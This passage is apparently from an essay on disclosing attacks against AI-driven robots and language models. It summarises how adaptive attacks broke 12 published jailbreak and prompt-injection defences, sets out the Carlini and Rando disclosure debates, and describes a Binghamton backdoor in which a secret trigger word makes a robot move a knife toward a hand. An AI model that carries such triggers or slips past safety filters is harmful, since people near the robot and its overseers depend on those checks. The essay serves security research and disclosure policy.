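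Arora and colleagues' results for patches were less consistent. By one method, patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks, and by another it increased them. The first attack came an average of 40 days after publication when there was no patch, but after only 16 days when a patch came out at the same time. They took this as a sign that attackers learn from patches.

Publication probably increased attacks, though by an uncertain amount. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* supports this conclusion. It compared fully disclosed flaws with flaws disclosed in a more limited way, and found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of their potential targets.

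If attempts are a fair measure of danger, an extra 0.74 attacks on top of 0.55 makes a public flaw a little over twice as dangerous as a secret one. That is far below the tenfold increase assumed in the model of notice periods. Vendors were also nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on a given day once a flaw was public, so on these figures the harm and benefit of publishing an unpatched flaw roughly cancelled out in the early 2000s.

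That calculation shouldn't reassure robot owners, because honeypots record attempts but not damage, and they miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation. The honeypot data also come from a time when attackers usually had to write a program to exploit a flaw. Attackers can use a shared password or a jailbreak without that step, so the danger could rise much more sharply after someone publishes one.

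### Twelve broken defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* examined whether defences for language models survive an attacker who studies them. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

The team did not need a fundamentally new attack. Their automated methods repeatedly rewrote and scored prompts, much as RoboPAIR does. For each defence, the team chose the method that seemed most likely to beat it and used plenty of computing power. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

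Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. One that had allowed 2% of attacks on a standard test allowed 96%. Circuit Breakers failed every time. Attackers got past a filter called PIGuard 71% of the time. On a selection of the tasks, the human participants collectively succeeded every time, compared with 69% for an automated search.

These results can count against publishing attacks. Researchers built defences from the public attacks, but the protection largely disappeared when the attacker adapted. Anyone who relied on one of these defences may have taken risks they would otherwise have avoided. Publishing a defence can also help attackers. MELON, a defence that relies partly on a hidden instruction, failed 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked. Shevlane and Dafoe had warned that attackers can sometimes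 exploit defensive knowledge.

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse their methods, but argue that withholding them would be more dangerous, because developers would go on trusting defences that don't work. They blame the failures on weak testing. The people who built the defences had often tested them on old prompts, or on general attacks not adapted to the defence. If so, defenders needed stronger public attacks to test against.

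Both readings fit the same numbers because they concern different benefits. The study is good evidence that strong attacks expose bad defences, but it doesn't show that those attacks lead to better defences. Exposure is still useful because a robot maker that learns its filter is unreliable can limit the robot's speed or keep it away from patients.

The more hopeful reading would be stronger if newer defences survived adaptive attacks by outsiders. GuardrailAgent detected 93.1% of attacks, but these were of known kinds, so the result is weak evidence that it would stop someone who had studied the filter. RoboGuard's 5.2% is more informative because its designers gave the attacker access to its internal state. But their attacker made only 15 queries to a language model per attempt, and Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should not count as secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can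 break it in a day.

Weak defences still have some value. Nasr and colleagues recommend filters as one layer of protection because filters stop some careless or unskilled attackers. These may well be the most common attackers a robot faces in a public corridor.

### The dispute among researchers

Nicholas Carlini, one of the leaders of that study, defended his work in *Why I attack* (Carlini, 2024). According to Carlini, Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, had accused him of not caring about improving security. Carlini argued that the right time to publish depends on whether anyone can fix the flaw. He gives time to anyone who can fix it, but if nobody can, he prefers to publish at once because every day of delay lets more people start relying on something broken.

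Carlini's example was Glaze, a tool from Zhao's group that adds faint noise to artists' pictures to stop AI developers from training on them. Once an artist posts a picture, nobody can update the copies others have downloaded. A developer could save thousands of pictures, wait for someone to defeat Glaze and then train on all of them. Carlini therefore did not wait for a fix, though he did send Zhao's group a draft to check for errors.

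The best reply is that Carlini considers the artists who might use Glaze in future but gives little weight to those who have already used it. He regards the damage to them as done, but that is true only if the people who want their pictures already have the attack or would soon find it. He thought the attack was quite simple, so this is plausible but not certain.

Another of Carlini's cases shows that his rule depends on whether people can protect themselves once they know about a flaw. As a first-year student at Berkeley, he found one that could have let him withdraw other students from the university. The system was so old that nobody who had built it still worked there. He kept quiet for four years because students couldn't stop using the system and no other university was likely to copy it. A hospital can switch off a robot, so his argument supports warning it quickly about a jailbreak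 that nobody can fix, though not necessarily publishing a working attack.

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Rando (2025) questioned the value of many attack papers and complained that researchers had turned jailbreaks into a contest for slightly higher success rates. He wanted new papers to reveal a new kind of weakness, break a supposedly strong defence, or examine a new kind of system. He noted that researchers still tested defences with the original attack by Zou and colleagues and mostly ignored its slightly improved successors. Publishing an improved attack can hardly have helped defenders if they don't use it.

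Rando also recorded some objections. Colleagues told him that even minor papers train new researchers and build up knowledge. He largely agreed, but thought the same people could achieve more by working on other problems. A stronger objection is that a small variation on a known attack can show that a vendor's fix doesn't work. Rando saw little scientific value in this, since researchers already know that such fixes are shallow, but it matters a great deal to anyone who relies on the fix. A private report to the vendor and a short public notice can meet that need, so the objection does little to justify another paper.

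RoboPAIR would probably pass Rando's test because commercial robots were a new kind of target, though BadRobot had come first. *The Attacker Moves Second* passes more easily because it broke defences that others had called strong, even though its methods were old. A paper that raised RoboPAIR's success rate by a few points on the same robots would fail the test.

Critics of open release argue that published code lets unskilled people carry out attacks, and that nobody can withdraw it afterwards. In one response to the dispute over GPT-2, a University of Washington team built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and published its code. The team argued that malicious people could build such a model anyway and that defenders needed one to study. But when they used a detector to remove the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect. A forger with a copy of the detector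 could filter articles the same way.

Supporters of release also say that somebody else would soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument. They want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Otherwise, everyone can excuse themselves by pointing to everyone else. This standard is demanding for a single finder, who can't stop a rival from publishing next week. But notice periods work the same way, since each finder accepts a delay that is worthwhile mainly because most others accept it too.

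Perhaps the best reply to the critics is that secrecy makes progress hard to measure. Rando accepts that commercial models have become harder to jailbreak in practice. He suspects this is mostly because companies have surrounded them with hidden components, but says outsiders find it increasingly difficult to tell whether he is right. That is a good reason to let independent researchers see attacks and defences in detail, and giving access only to vetted researchers would meet much of that need.

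Reporting a jailbreak can also lead to a response that hurts defenders. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, describes how one report led to export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Katie Moussouris, who had announced Microsoft's change of terminology in 2010, objected that the model had mainly been repairing insecure code, which is what defenders need. If she is right, the export controls made defence harder.

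### Whether robot makers use published defences

Publishing attacks can't make robots safer unless somebody installs the defences, and there is little sign yet that makers have done so. The nearest example from 2026 is Nvidia's Halos for Robotics, announced on 22 June. 中村 (2026, *フィジカルAIの次の焦点は「安全」へ*) reports that Halos can use cameras around a factory to watch for people and vehicles, and slow or stop a robot when necessary. Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, was the first company to adopt it.

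Such a system could limit the harm from a jailbreak because it responds to where people are, not to what someone has told the robot. But Nvidia developed it from its work on self-driving cars, and Agility wanted it to improve the detection of people. The RoboPAIR team warned Nvidia and other companies in 2024, which may have had some influence, though nothing in the announcement suggests it.

Some researchers now publish an attack and a defence together, so makers don't have to invent their own defence. Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* describes two 2026 papers from Binghamton University. In one, the team tampered with a language model so that a secret word in an ordinary request made a robot move a toy knife to a plastic hand. The other presents a defence that checks each step of a plan in light of the earlier steps. For example, throwing away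 a cardboard box may be harmless unless the robot has just put somebody's medicine in it. One of the researchers called the defence "reasonably accurate", which suggests it may miss some dangerous actions.

Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous* reports that the team considers the attack practical because many robot companies use models someone else trained. Those companies can ask where a model came from and who has altered it, even if they never install the defence.

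Some makers may have adopted a published defence without announcing it, just as some fix flaws without telling customers. Researchers could find out by asking the companies they warned what they changed, and reporting the answers a year later. The RoboPAIR team is well placed to do this because it has already spoken to three makers and has a defence to offer them.
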